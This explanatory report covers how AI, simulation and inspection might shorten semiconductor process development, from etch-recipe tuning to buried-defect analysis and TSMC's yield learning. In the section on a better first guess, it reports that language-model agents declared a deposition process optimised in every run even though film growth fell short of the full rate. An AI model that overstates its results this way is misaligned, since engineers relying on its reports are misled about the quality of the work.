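The score in Lam's game was money, and the study did not measure calendar time. A rough estimate is possible from the prices. Suppose the expert spent $20,000 before the handover, on four batches of four recipes. The remaining $32,000 would pay for 16 recipes from the algorithm, tested one at a time. Fried put a real experiment at half a day per recipe. The time saved then depends on whether a batch of four takes as long as four separate experiments or only as long as one:

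| | Recipes | Rounds | Cost | Days if each recipe takes half a day | Days if each batch takes half a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 84 | 21 | $105,000 | 42 | 10.5 |
| Expert, then algorithm | 32 | 20 | $52,000 | 16 | 10 |

If the recipes have to queue for one machine and one microscope, the partnership is about 2.6 times faster. But if the lab can process and measure a batch in parallel, the partnership saves almost no time, because the algorithm replaced parallel trials with serial rounds. The $20,000 handover cost is an assumption, but any figure from $10,000 to $30,000 gives 17 to 23 rounds, compared with the expert's 21.

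An algorithm can also propose several recipes at once. If it proposed the 16 recipes in batches of four, and each recipe were as useful as when proposed singly, it would need four rounds instead of 16, and the whole job would take eight rounds. This is optimistic, because the algorithm can't use the result of one recipe to choose another in the same batch.

The game also left out some of the difficulties of real etching. Lam's team added no random variation to the simulation, so a recipe gave almost the same result each time, while real machines drift. Players could always solve the problem by adjusting the 11 settings they were given, so nobody had to think of adding a new gas, as the engineers did in the first section's trench example.

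### What simulations and emulators can replace

Lam's game depended on a process simulation, a program that calculates the result of a manufacturing step from physical equations. An emulator is a faster statistical model that learns to reproduce a simulation's results from many examples. Engineers speak of a digital twin when they keep a simulation matched to one particular machine or production line by feeding it that machine's data. Fried compared the cost and time of a single recipe tested in each way:

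| | Cost per recipe | Time per recipe | Recipes in 24 hours, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real experiment | $1,000 | half a day | 2 |
| Simulation | $0.11 | 8 minutes | 180 |
| Emulator | $0.0000003 | 0.0013 seconds | about 66 million |

On the same slide, Lam advertises "10,000x lower cost" for its simulation products. This is roughly the ratio between the first two rows, but it is an equipment maker's sales claim and applies to one trial, not a finished recipe. In Lam's own contest, the best use of algorithms halved the cost of the finished recipe. Fried also stressed that virtual experiments do not replace real ones, and described virtual process development as "no panacea, but close!"

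Simulations are most reliable where scientists know the equations and can measure the inputs. Lam's program handles the geometry of an etch well. It treats the surface of the hole as a moving boundary and calculates how many ions and reactive particles reach each point, allowing for shadows cast by the walls and particles that bounce off them. It then calculates how fast each part of the surface moves and redraws the hole as it would be a moment later. Chipmakers also use optical simulations to predict how light will pass through a mask, so they can correct the pattern before the mask is made. They can also use a transistor's shape and materials to calculate how much current it will carry.

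Chemistry is harder to simulate. Lam's team did not know many of the reaction rates, so they took values from published work and their own measurements, then adjusted the simulator until it reproduced the trends in real etches. These measurements do not exist for a gas or material that nobody has tried. New nodes often need new chemistry, so simulation is often weakest for the processes where it would be most useful.

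Machines also change as coatings build up on chamber walls and parts wear out, so a recipe that worked last month may give a different result today. A simulation includes these changes only if someone measures them and updates it. Fabs do this partly with virtual measurement, covered in the section on finding buried defects.

Rare defects are another problem. Suppose one hole in a billion fails because a particle landed on it. A chip with ten billion holes would then have ten failures on average. Running an emulator a billion times would take about 15 days, but it would find none of these failures, because it was trained on simulations without particles.

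Finally, Lam's program simulated only one step, so it would not reproduce the unexpected interactions between steps that Appleyard and colleagues described. Engineers can link simulations of many steps, but errors in one then carry over to the next.

An emulator has the same gaps as the simulation behind it and adds errors of its own. For *EPreNet*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026) simulated 918 etches of silicon dioxide and trained a neural network on 734 of them. The simulations took 331.5 hours, or about 1,300 seconds each. The network takes 0.039 seconds to predict one image of the etch as it deepens. Its images of the other 184 simulated etches scored 0.992 on a standard similarity scale, where 1 is a perfect match.

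When the researchers tried the network on two real etches, the similarity fell to about 0.93. Most of each image is plain background, so a small drop in similarity can reflect a large error in the etched shape. In one of the etches, the error in the trench's bottom width, which engineers need to get right, was five times as large as on simulated data. The network also needed images of the early part of each real etch to predict the rest, so it could not entirely replace the experiment. The researchers attribute part of the drop to differences between simulated and real images, and note that they trained the network on only one material and gas mixture.

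Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*. They expect engineers to explore mainly with simulations and AI models and to use wafers for occasional calibration and checking. Their examples include algorithms that cut the number of rounds needed to correct a mask pattern, and studies that found good wet-etching conditions with far fewer physical trials. But their argument rests on separate successes, and the mask example comes from optics, where the physics is unusually well known. They also list trust in the models and consistency between stages as open problems.

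### Trials on real wafers and films

Several groups have since tested algorithms on real machines, in wafer cutting and thin-film work. These trials are only indirect evidence about plasma etching, but they include drift, measurement error and equipment failures.

In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025) used Bayesian optimisation to choose the settings for a laser that cuts finished wafers into chips. The project included staff from ASMPT, a chip-equipment company. Like Lam's etch, the cutting process had 11 settings. A technician judged the first 117 iterations only by microscope, because testing a chip's strength means breaking it. The next 57 included strength tests. The whole project used four production wafers and took about three weeks.

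The algorithm saved expert labour, because a technician could run the experiments, but it saved neither time nor wafers, since an engineer normally gets two to four weeks and two or three wafers for this job. Its recipe was somewhat better, cutting 3.25 wafers an hour, compared with 3.01 for a recipe that an engineer had developed from a standard starting point, and the chips were about as strong. An engineer then spent one more round improving the algorithm's recipe and reached 4.03 wafers an hour. In Lam's contest the engineer went first, but the two results are compatible because this algorithm started with standard recipes and with what it had learned on plain silicon wafers.

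*Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* (Wakabayashi, Ogawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Japanese telecoms company NTT that deposits gallium oxide, a material for power electronics. It uses sputtering, in which plasma knocks atoms off a solid target and they settle on the wafer. Bayesian optimisation chose the temperature, power and two gas flows, a robot arm moved the wafers, and software analysed each film. People still loaded the wafers, up to five at a time, and carried the finished films to the measuring instrument.

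The system made 66 films and found its best one on run 56, after about eight working days. A person working by hand later matched that quality in 65 runs, which the team estimated would take about 22 working days at three runs a day. The automated system was about 2.7 times faster but needed only 14% fewer runs. The team credits most of the gain to the system's higher output of seven or eight runs a day. The comparison may understate the algorithm's advantage, because the person followed rules that the team had extracted from the system's data.

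Under these simple rules, the four settings had almost independent effects, apart from a modest interaction between temperature and oxygen. The person adjusted one setting at a time, then varied temperature and oxygen together, and by run 85 had made a better film than the algorithm's best. This partly answers the worry that engineers will reject recipes they cannot explain, although a process with four mostly independent settings is much easier to explain than a deep etch with 11.

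Language models can also bring written knowledge to a task and write the machine's instructions. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent, a language model that can operate software, control of the recipes on a real sputtering machine. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in the runs that counted toward the results. It had to deposit 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nm thick, within a 3% tolerance the team had set in advance.

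The agent calculated the layer times from deposition rates in the laboratory's records. The first two mirrors used the same recipe, and their layer pairs were 20.5% and 19.6% too thick. Carbon was depositing about 30% faster than the records indicated. From the X-ray measurements, the agent fitted a simple rule,

thickness = r × (t − t₀)

where r is the deposition rate, t is the time, and t₀ is about six seconds lost at the start of each layer. For carbon, the new rate was 0.05516 nm per second, so 103.55 seconds would give 5.38 nm, the thickness it needed. It shortened the carbon time from 133 seconds to that figure and lengthened the ruthenium time. The next mirror was off by 2.26%, and after one more correction the error fell to 0.79%.

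The agent's arithmetic on the first recipe was correct, and the control software raised no errors. An emulator of the machine had also run a recipe with the same layer times without any alarm, but it modelled only the equipment and could not predict the film. The team learned that the records were out of date only by making a mirror and measuring it. Another time, the machine completed the entire recipe with no sample in the holder, because neither the agent nor the software could detect its absence.

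The trial was small, with four scored mirrors and two corrections. The team planned to make a mirror from a human-written recipe for comparison but never did, so the result doesn't show that the agent was faster than an engineer. The lead author also owns the company that sells the control software, although the paper reports 16 faults in the interface between the agent and the machine.

### Fewer rounds or a better first guess?

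A good first guess can save several rounds. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, tested agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on a simulated atomic layer deposition machine. The agents had to find how long to expose the wafer to each of the two gases. For a slow-reacting process, the o3 agent needed an average of eight rounds when it started from exposures of 0.2 seconds, which were much too short, and about four when it started from 2 seconds. For GPT-5, the average fell from about six rounds to four.

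The agents also produced worse recipes when they started from short exposures. They declared the slow process optimised in every run, but the films grew at only 86% to 92% of the full rate on average, compared with 99% when the starting exposures were longer. Both models are now old, and newer ones may check their work better, but a good starting point helps whichever model is used.

In Lam's contest, a simulation that provided such a starting point would mainly replace rough tuning. Fine-tuning can take more than half of an engineer's work on a project like this, according to Fried. If it took half of the expert's 21 rounds, a perfect simulation of the rough stage would still leave about ten. Those rounds would be much harder to remove, because small errors matter most close to the target. Fried says the physics "seems to break down" at this stage, and Kanarik and colleagues expect engineers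 to keep needing new data there even with better models.

Real experiments therefore have a minimum number of rounds as well as a minimum time per round. Even if the first recipe is right, engineers need one round to confirm it. If the machine has drifted, as in the X-ray mirror trial, they need at least one more to correct it. An engineer could get the mirror right on the first attempt by measuring the machine's current deposition rates beforehand, but that measurement is also a physical run. For a single step on a familiar machine, AI and simulation might cut twenty rounds to between five and ten. The estimate of five assumes that algorithms can propose useful batches and that the target doesn't require a new chemistry.

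At half a day per round, this would save roughly five to eight days per recipe. Teams can develop many steps at the same time, so the savings don't add up across the flow. A full-flow run takes about 50 days even as a hot lot, so avoiding one would save more time than removing all 21 of the expert's rounds. To do that, a simulation would have to predict how hundreds of steps affect one another, but each of the trials described here covered only one process.

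## Finding a buried defect: inspection and failure analysis

Engineers tuning a single etch can cut the wafer open and see the result within hours. A fault in a full-flow run is harder to find, because it may affect one connection in hundreds of millions and lie beneath dozens of later layers. Finding such faults takes up part of the month in each learning cycle that isn't spent processing wafers.

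An open contact is a typical example. Contacts are the metal plugs that connect transistors to the wiring above, and an open contact has a gap that stops the current. *e-Beam Detection of Buried Open Defects in Semiconductor Device* (Owusu-Boahen, Kuo and colleagues, 2019) describes how Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, detected this fault and traced it to a likely cause. It does not report how long each stage took, so the times here come from other sources, mostly companies that sell the equipment.

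### Looking for a gap under the surface

Fabs first inspect wafers with light. A machine photographs the surface, and software marks places where one chip looks different from its neighbours. This usually takes a few minutes to a few hours per wafer, depending on how small a defect the fab wants to find, and does not harm the wafer. Engineers then examine the marked places with an electron microscope, as Applied Materials' *Separating the Signal from the Noise* describes.

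Light can't resolve the smallest defects and shows little below the surface. Strojwas, Brozek and colleagues (2022), in *Novel E-beam Techniques for Inspection and Monitoring*, note that a short between a contact and a transistor's gate is invisible at every stage of manufacturing. Voids inside vias, the plugs that connect wiring layers, are also invisible from above.

Samsung's team used voltage contrast, a method that uses an electron beam to check whether a structure has an electrical connection below it. The beam knocks electrons out of the metal, and an electric field above the wafer pulls them towards a detector. A good contact draws replacement electrons up from the silicon, so it keeps emitting and looks bright. An open contact can't replace the electrons it loses, so it becomes positively charged, holds some of them back, and looks dark. A short makes a structure bright when it should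 be dark. The team took a wafer off the line just after the fab had filled and polished the contacts, scanned it, and found several dark contacts.

The scan doesn't require cutting the wafer, but the beam can damage it. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *E-Beam Inspection Proves Essential For Advanced Nodes*, a higher beam energy gives a clearer picture faster but may harm delicate structures, while a lower energy gives a weaker signal. Chipmakers accept this risk because they have few alternatives. In Applied Materials' *Defect Detection Takes Center Stage During SPIE*, Kale Beckwitt of Intel says Intel "relied critically" on electron beams to find some defects in its last few nodes before gate-all-around transistors.

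### Scanning for a few failures in a billion

PDF Solutions, which sells inspection machines and software, has published a more detailed case study of voided vias. In *Advanced High Throughput e-Beam Inspection with DirectScan*, Strojwas, Miyoshi and colleagues (2022) scanned more than 20 billion patterns in one wiring layer of a 7 nm product and sorted them into six families by layout. They compared a wafer from the standard process with one made using a changed recipe at that layer.

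In the worst family, which had 2.4 billion sites on each wafer, the failure rate fell from 11.3 to 0.8 per billion, or from about 27 failures to 2. In another family, the rate rose from 0.9 to 2.8 per billion, or from about 4 failures to 12. In a third, with 810 million sites, failures rose from one to two, which could easily be chance. Across all six families, the total fell from about 45 failures to about 23. The comparison covered one wafer of each kind, so some of the difference may have had other causes.

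The company reports that the change improved yield by more than 5%. This improvement would have been hard to detect from the yields of finished wafers, because it was smaller than the normal variation between wafers. Without the scan, the chipmaker would have had to finish and test many more lots.

A scan for rare defects must cover a huge number of sites. If each site fails with probability p, the chance of finding no failures among N sites is about e^(−Np). For a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, N must be about 3/p. If one site in a billion fails, the scan must cover about 3 billion sites.

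Fabs also limit how long a wafer can wait between steps, because exposed surfaces react with air and moisture. Strojwas and colleagues give a limit of two to four hours, and their colleague Michael Yu told Semiconductor Engineering that leading-edge fabs allow slightly less than two hours.

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². ASML's *HMI eScan 430* gives a top speed of 1,000 mm² an hour for voltage contrast. ASML (2022) says that its 25-beam eScan 1100 is up to 15 times faster than single-beam machines. PDF's eProbe 250 views a square 45 micrometres wide while the wafer moves beneath it at 20 mm per second for the smallest features, or up to 100 mm per second for larger ones. Multiplying the width by the speed gives its scan rate:

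| Machine | Area per hour | Time for a whole wafer | Share of wafer in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| eScan 430 | 1,000 mm² | 71 hours | 3% |
| eProbe 250, smallest features | 3,240 mm² | 22 hours | 9% |
| eProbe 250, larger features | 16,200 mm² | 4.4 hours | 46% |
| eScan 1100, if 15 times the eScan 430 | 15,000 mm² | 4.7 hours | 42% |

The eProbe is fast partly because its software picks out the places in the chip design where a failure would matter, and the beam skips the rest. In two hours at the slower speed, it would have found two or three of the 27 failures in the worst family, and probably none after the recipe change.

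PDF's customers sometimes divide a full scan among about ten wafers, so that each wafer waits only about two hours. The whole scan still takes one machine 22 hours, but ten machines could finish it in a little over two. Adding machines shortens the wait as long as all ten wafers have the same fault.

Choosing where to scan also helps. *You Only Look Once Voltage Contrast* (2025) describes a neural network that predicts from the chip design whether a good contact will look bright or dark, which depends on how the transistors below it connect. Engineers can then direct the scan to the densest areas. Even so, full-chip inspection of whole wafers is impractical for yield ramp and production, according to the paper's abstract, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Full-Chip Voltage Contrast Inference Using Deep Learning*.

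### Waiting for later layers

Voltage contrast can find a gap in a contact as soon as the fab has filled the contact with metal. But a weak transistor in a memory cell may have no visible effect until wiring connects the cell, and a circuit that runs slightly too slowly can be detected only on a nearly complete chip. Kirby and Gu, in *Failure analysis on advanced logic devices*, report that electrical tests at the end of the process are finding more defects, including subtle timing failures, despite earlier inspection.

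In the electrical test of a finished wafer, fine probes touch each chip and a tester runs programs on it. The test usually takes hours per wafer and leaves the chips usable, but the wait to reach it is much longer. Suppose a process has 80 mask layers and the contacts are at the 25th. From there, the wafer needs another 34 days to reach the test at the hot-lot pace of 50 days for the whole flow, and more than 80 days at an ordinary pace of 120. Scanning the contacts when they are made avoids this wait, which is consistent with the "several weeks" that Strojwas and colleagues say an early scan can save.

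Engineers can make more faults visible early by adding test structures, small patterns that the beam can read easily and that fail in one known way. PDF placed 105 million of them on each chip of a 7 nm product, in space that designers would otherwise fill with dummy cells. Each had a metal pad that turned dark for a break or bright for a short, and intermediate shades indicated small leakage currents that the final test often misses. *In-Line Process Window Monitoring using Voltage Contrast Inspection* (Patterson, Kang and colleagues, 2008) describes a much earlier use of test structures at IBM, to find the safest process settings without waiting for finished wafers.

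Short-loop runs also save wafer time. To study voided vias, a fab can build two wiring layers and the vias between them on a blank wafer, which takes about three mask layers, or two days at the hot-lot pace. But a short loop may not reproduce the problem in full. Semiconductor Digest describes an older case in which engineers moving an aluminium-filling process to a pilot line could not determine the scale of its defects from short-loop tests and turned to electron-beam inspection.

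### From a dark spot to a cause

A dark contact on a scan has a known position, so engineers can go straight to it. A failure in the final test may show only that a circuit gave the wrong answer, so engineers must first locate the fault. Kirby and Gu, who work for the microscope maker Thermo Fisher Scientific, describe the usual sequence. A laser narrows the location to a few hundred nanometres, and an electron beam then narrows it to a few tens. Engineers strip off the upper layers with an ion beam and touch tiny probes to individual transistors to find the one that fails.

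The newest chips make this harder. Power wiring on the back of the wafer blocks the laser, which normally enters from that side. *SEM-based Nanoprobing and Active Voltage Contrast in Advanced GAA Device FA* (2026) describes three faults in 2 nm circuits that optical methods alone could not locate precisely enough. Engineers traced them by detecting faint light from the failing circuit and combining this with probing and voltage contrast.

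Next, an ion beam cuts out a slice a few tens of nanometres thick that contains the defect. A transmission electron microscope sends electrons through the slice to image its atomic structure, and X-rays from the slice identify its elements. In Samsung's case, the image showed a wide gap between the contact and the transistor, and the X-ray map showed a lot of fluorine there. The team concluded that leftover process gas had probably reacted with other materials while the fab was filling the contacts, leaving compounds that blocked the connection.

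| Stage | Time | Effect on the wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Optical inspection | minutes to hours | none |
| Voltage contrast | 2–4 hours for a sample, up to about 3 days for a whole wafer | possible beam damage |
| Electrical test of finished wafer | hours, after weeks of further processing | probe marks only |
| Locating the fault | hours to days | destroys the chip once engineers strip its layers |
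| Cutting the slice | hours, or days by hand | destroys the chip |
| Electron microscopy | 6–12 minutes per slice | uses only the slice |
| Identifying the cause | hours to weeks | none, but the fix needs new wafers |

The microscope time is based on Kirby and Gu's statement that laboratories now need to process 5–10 samples an hour. The slicing time comes from Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells automated alternatives. The times for locating the fault and identifying the cause are rough estimates. *Semiconductor Failure Analysis*, by the commercial testing company Infinita Lab, says a complex investigation takes several weeks, far longer than the microscope needs. Most of that time probably goes to queues, preparation and discussion.

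### What automation has sped up

Slicing is becoming less dependent on experts. *Leveraging Automation of TEM Sample Preparation for Increased Throughput and Reproducible Results* (2025) tested software that uses AI to steer the ion beam through every step. It succeeded on 96% of 30 silicon samples, kept their thickness within 10 nm, and cut operators' time by 40%. This does not make the ion beam faster, but the machine can also work overnight. Plain silicon is easier to prepare than a single buried defect, where a failed cut may destroy the only specimen. According to *Comparison of Manual and Semi-Automated FIB Sample Preparation Techniques for TEM Characterization* (2025), TechInsights now uses both semi-automated and manual preparation and chooses between them for each device.

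AI can also sort defect images. In *Semiconductor SEM Image Defect Classification Using Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning*, Huang, Sieg and colleagues (2025) adapted a general image model to more than 7,400 images of 11 defect types from IBM's research fab in Albany, New York. The adapted model reached over 90% accuracy with 5 labelled examples of each type from one layer and 15 from another. New processes produce unfamiliar defects, so it helps that the model needs few examples. An Applied Materials manager told Semiconductor Engineering that such tools had cut manual review in production fabs by up to 50%.

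Sorting images is easier than explaining them. *SemiFA* (2026) describes AI agents that classify defects and draft failure-analysis reports. In a test on 140 images, the classifier labelled some defective wafers as clean, so an engineer who relied on it could miss a fault.

A third use of AI is virtual measurement, which predicts a wafer's dimensions from the temperatures, pressures and other signals that a machine records while processing it. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with Samsung in *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, using two sets of etched wafers, one of 899 and one of 5,798. They trained models on the earliest quarter of each set and kept the latest 60% for a blind test. They scored the models with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

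Their method scored 0.96 on the first set and 0.21 on the second. A simple model that they never updated scored about −0.6 on both, because the machines had drifted. The 0.96 is less impressive than it looks because the wafers' dimensions varied much more during this blind test than in an earlier test on the same set. They also jumped suddenly, so a model could score well by following large changes. In the earlier test, the method scored only 0.19 although its typical error was smaller. The method also received each wafer's true measurement after predicting it, and a fab that measures only a few wafers would correct its model more slowly. Because the method predicts average dimensions, it can't find a single void among a billion vias.

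### Which waits would remain

In the 80-layer example, suppose the electrical test takes a day, a scan of the contacts takes a day, and a team needs two weeks to locate, slice and explain the fault by hand. If automation cut the two weeks to one day, the time from making the bad contact to identifying its cause would be:

| | Analysis by hand | Automated analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical test of finished wafer | 49 days | 36 days |
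| Scan at the contact layer | 15 days | 2 days |

Automation saves 13 days in both rows, but that is only about a quarter of the wait when the fault appears at the final test. The other 34 days are wafer time. Once the team has a fix, a new hot lot needs about 16 days to reach the contacts, so even the fastest route takes about 18 days per round. The Rapidus estimate includes three days for work outside wafer processing, which is therefore plausible only if the fault shows up early and machines are free when the wafer arrives.

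Much of the two weeks is labour and queueing, which better software, more instruments and priority for urgent samples could reduce. The scan itself is limited by the number of electrons that reach the detector. Suppose a good contact gives 100 electrons on average, with random variation of about the square root of that, or 10. To keep false alarms down to about 20 among 20 billion contacts, the alarm threshold must be 40 electrons, which is about six times the variation below the average. A fully open contact that gives 20 electrons is easy to find, but a partly voided one that gives 60 almost always passes.

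Keeping the beam on each contact four times as long raises the average to 400 electrons but the variation to only 20. The threshold becomes 280, so the partly voided contact, at 240, almost always sets off the alarm. But a 22-hour scan would then take up to 88 hours, and each contact would receive four times the dose. Splitting the scan among more machines would save time but wouldn't reduce the dose. EDFA (2025), a failure-analysis magazine, describes short exposures as an essential safeguard against damage to transistors.

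Engineers can get more information from the same electron dose by choosing which electrons to detect based on their energy. In nanosheet transistors, where the gate wraps around a stack of thin silicon layers, the defect may be a trace of silicon-germanium that an etch should have removed from between the layers. Xiao, Wang and colleagues at ASML found that most of the slowest and fastest electrons come from the surface and add noise, so they filtered out those electrons to image the buried structure.

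## Reaching mature yield: TSMC's nodes from 7 to 2 nanometres

A new process has many kinds of faults, and each kind needs its own diagnosis and fix. Engineers must remove most of these faults before the chipmaker can sell chips at a profit. TSMC has done this for one node after another, and its published dates and defect figures allow a rough estimate of how many learning cycles the work takes.

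### From defects to working chips

Engineers track their progress with defect density, written D0, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre. If defects land at random, a chip of area A has A × D0 defects on average. Imagine dividing the chip into n tiny squares, each with a chance of A × D0/n of containing a defect. The chance that every square escapes is (1 − A × D0/n)ⁿ, and as the squares shrink this approaches the Poisson formula:

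yield = exp(−A × D0)

Large AI chips have an area of about 8 cm², close to the most that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The formula gives them much lower yields than a small chip of 1 cm²:

| D0 | 1 cm² chip | 8 cm² AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

A 300 mm wafer holds about 60 of the large chips. About one of them works at a D0 of 0.5, and about 27 work at 0.1. A process can therefore be good enough for phone chips while yielding almost no working AI chips. Halving D0 from 0.1 to 0.05 matters little for phone chips but gives 50% more working AI chips per wafer.

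Real defects tend to cluster. A scratch may kill three neighbouring chips and leave the rest of the wafer clean, so the Poisson formula is too pessimistic for large chips. A common correction is

yield = (1 + A × D0/α)^(−α)

where a smaller α means stronger clustering. With α = 2, the 8 cm² chip yields 11% at a D0 of 0.5 and 51% at 0.1. Designers of large chips also add spare circuits, so that they can switch off a faulty part and still sell the chip. Neither formula covers chips that fail for other reasons, such as transistors that are all slightly too slow.

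### TSMC's defect curves

*'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'* (Cutress, 2020) reports the absolute figures that TSMC announced for 7 nm in 2019 and for 5 nm in August 2020. TSMC had expected to start volume production of 5 nm in early 2020.

| Node | Time since volume production began | D0 | Yield of an 8 cm² chip (Poisson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | about 9 months | 0.09 | 49% |
| 5 nm | roughly 6 months | 0.10–0.11 | 41–45% |

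TSMC expected 5 nm to fall below 0.10 in the following quarter. An older process had already done better. In about 2016, while TSMC was expanding 16 nm production, the design-software company Cadence reported a record low of under 0.06.

In 2025 TSMC showed defect density curves for its 7, 5, 3 and 2 nm nodes, running from three quarters before volume production to six quarters after it. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* gives no absolute values and prints a copy of the chart redrawn by an image generator. Defect density fell sharply at all four nodes as production grew, with 5 nm improving fastest early on and 7 nm more gradually. The 2 nm node was then two quarters away from volume production, and TSMC put its defect density below that of the other three at the same stage. Tom's Hardware also describes the 2 nm curve as starting above the 5 nm one. Both statements can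 be true only if the curves crossed within a single quarter, because the chart had only one quarter of 2 nm data.

The curves are also less informative than they look, because TSMC aligns them by the start of volume production, and it chooses that date. If a node is in trouble, the company can wait until the defects have fallen before starting, and the curve will look as good as its predecessor's. The delay instead lengthens the gap between nodes. TSMC was aiming for a new node every two years, but Gwennap, in *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait*, expected the first 3 nm production chips to ship three years after 5 nm. Volume production of 2 nm began about three years after that of 3 nm.

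Some of the improvement at 5 nm probably came from better machines. Cutress points out that one EUV step replaced about four steps on older lithography machines, and each step can create a defect.

TSMC claims that its yield learning curve improved at 2 nm despite the more complex transistor, according to Nenni (2026) in *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology*. In October 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said yield at 2 nm was good, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44%*. Sales support him to some extent, since 2 nm rose from 3% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 8% in the third, or from roughly $1.2 billion to $3.7 billion (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*). But neither Wei nor Nenni gave a defect density.

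Press reports have filled the gap with conflicting yield figures. *台积电2nm芯片“翻车”了？* (互联鱼, 2026) gives a 2 nm yield of 60% to 70% in one passage and 90% in another, without a checkable source. Both could be right, because yield depends on chip area. At a D0 of 0.1 defects per cm², a 1 cm² chip yields 90% and a 4 cm² chip yields 67%, so a yield figure is almost useless for judging the process unless the chip's area is also given.

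### How many learning cycles?

The simplest estimate divides a node's development time by its cycle time, as if engineers ran one full-flow lot, studied it, and only then started the next. According to *Technology Leadership*, a page of TSMC's 2013 annual report, the company began developing 10 nm that year and planned volume production for 2016. TSMC was already reserving factory capacity for 2 nm development at the time of its 2019 report, and it began volume production on schedule in 2025. The opening section's estimate for A14 was about four years. According to 张 in *台积电法说会*, Wei confirmed in October 2026 that volume production is due in 2028, after trial production in 2027.

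Cycle times have to come from general industry figures rather than TSMC's own. An ordinary lot took about 60 days at 10 nm and takes about 120 at 2 nm. In Koike's chart, hot lots finish in a little under half the time, so the table assumes 25 days at 10 nm and 50 days at both 2 nm and A14. The last column adds the month per cycle that Semiconductor Engineering allowed for measurement and analysis.

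| Node | Development time | Rounds with ordinary lots | Rounds with hot lots | Rounds with hot lots and a month's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nm | 3 years | 18 | 44 | 20 |
| 2 nm | 6 years | 18 | 44 | 27 |
| A14 | 4 years | 12 | 29 | 18 |

These figures are upper limits on the number of strictly serial rounds, because engineers spend part of each period on short loops and pathfinding before a full process flow exists. The 2 nm figure is probably the most inflated, since TSMC may have counted early research as development.

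A fab starts new development lots before earlier ones finish. If it starts one lot a week and each takes 120 days, 17 more lots are already in the fab when the first one finishes. Engineers started all 17 without knowing the first lot's final test result. Over four years the fab would start about 208 lots, but the longest chain in which each lot starts after the previous one's result would have only 12 lots. Overlapping the lots gives engineers more trials per round without increasing the number of rounds.

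Starting a lot every week shortens some rounds, though. In the previous section's 80-layer example, the contacts are at the 25th layer, which an ordinary lot reaches after about 38 days. If the final test of the first lot reveals bad contacts on day 120, engineers can still change the recipe for lots started from day 84 onwards, which have not yet reached that layer. If diagnosis takes no time, the first corrected lot finishes on day 204, so this round takes 84 days instead of 120. If a scan finds the fault as soon as the fab has made the contacts, the following week's lot can carry the fix. Rounds are longest for faults that start in the early layers and appear only in the final test.

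Published counts of learning cycles are lower than the table's. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), Chiang, who became TSMC's head of research and development in 1997, recalls about six cycles per generation in the 0.13 µm era, plus short loops. At the time, TSMC took a year to a year and a half to develop a generation, so each cycle took two to three months. Semiconductor Engineering estimated 8 to 12 cycles for fin-shaped transistors, as noted in the opening section. Both figures are rough, and Chiang was recalling a conversation from about twenty years earlier.

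A simple model shows how such counts could arise. Suppose a new baseline starts at a D0 of 5, which would ruin more than 99% of 1 cm² chips, and each round removes a fixed share of the remaining defects. Reaching 0.1 requires a 50-fold reduction. That takes 18 rounds if each removes 20%, 11 if each removes 30%, and 6 if each removes half. The starting point and the fixed share are assumptions, but the results range from Chiang's count to the lowest figure in the table's last column.

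A current node therefore plausibly needs from about 8 to perhaps 25 successive full-flow rounds, and 10 to 15 seems most likely. In the model, if AI improved diagnosis enough for engineers to remove half the defects per round instead of 30%, they would need five fewer rounds, saving more than a year at 80 days each. The model assumes that the share of defects removed stays the same in every round, but it probably falls, because engineers fix the common faults first and the remaining ones are harder to find.

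### What high volume reveals

If a process has 1,000 steps that contribute equally to a D0 of 0.1 defects per cm², each step causes one killer defect per 10,000 cm², or about one dead chip in every 14 wafers of 300 mm. By the rule from the previous section, a team would need to inspect about 42 wafers after a step, without missing any defects, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that the step caused. This is more than the 25 wafers in a development lot.

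Comparing two recipes also takes more wafers as the process improves. To distinguish a 5% reduction in D0 from chance, engineers need to count roughly 3,200 defects under the old recipe. The new recipe would then produce 160 fewer, about twice the random variation of 80 in the difference. At a D0 of 0.5, this takes about 9 wafers per recipe, but at 0.1 it takes 45. In practice it would take more, because wafers also differ from one another. An AI system that reads the data perfectly would need just as many wafers.

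The rarest faults may not appear during development at all. If a sticking valve ruins one wafer in 1,000, a team needs to process about 3,000 wafers for a 95% chance of catching the fault at least once. At one lot of 25 wafers a week, that takes 120 weeks. Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC muscle encore sa production de puces en 2 nm* (2026) relays a report that TSMC was making about 20,000 wafers of 2 nm chips a month in late July. At that rate, 3,000 wafers take about four and a half days.

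Production also runs a recipe on more machines, including some in worse condition. When Chiang arrived at TSMC, one of its transistor designers would pick any combination of settings that met the requirements without checking nearby settings. Even if a small deviation from the chosen settings makes the chip fail, a short trial on one well-kept machine may look perfect. In production, the same step runs on many machines that drift in different directions, and some will reach the failing settings.

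Chiang's example comes from the 0.18 µm generation. TSMC replaced the insulator between its metal wires, a film deposited from a gas, with a liquid that spreads across the spinning wafer and hardens. The liquid was cheaper and gave a flatter surface. It passed the reliability tests in development, but chips began to have reliability problems after TSMC started high-volume production. Engineers worked through Christmas and the Chinese New Year to bring back the old material. Chiang says Texas Instruments had the same experience with the liquid.

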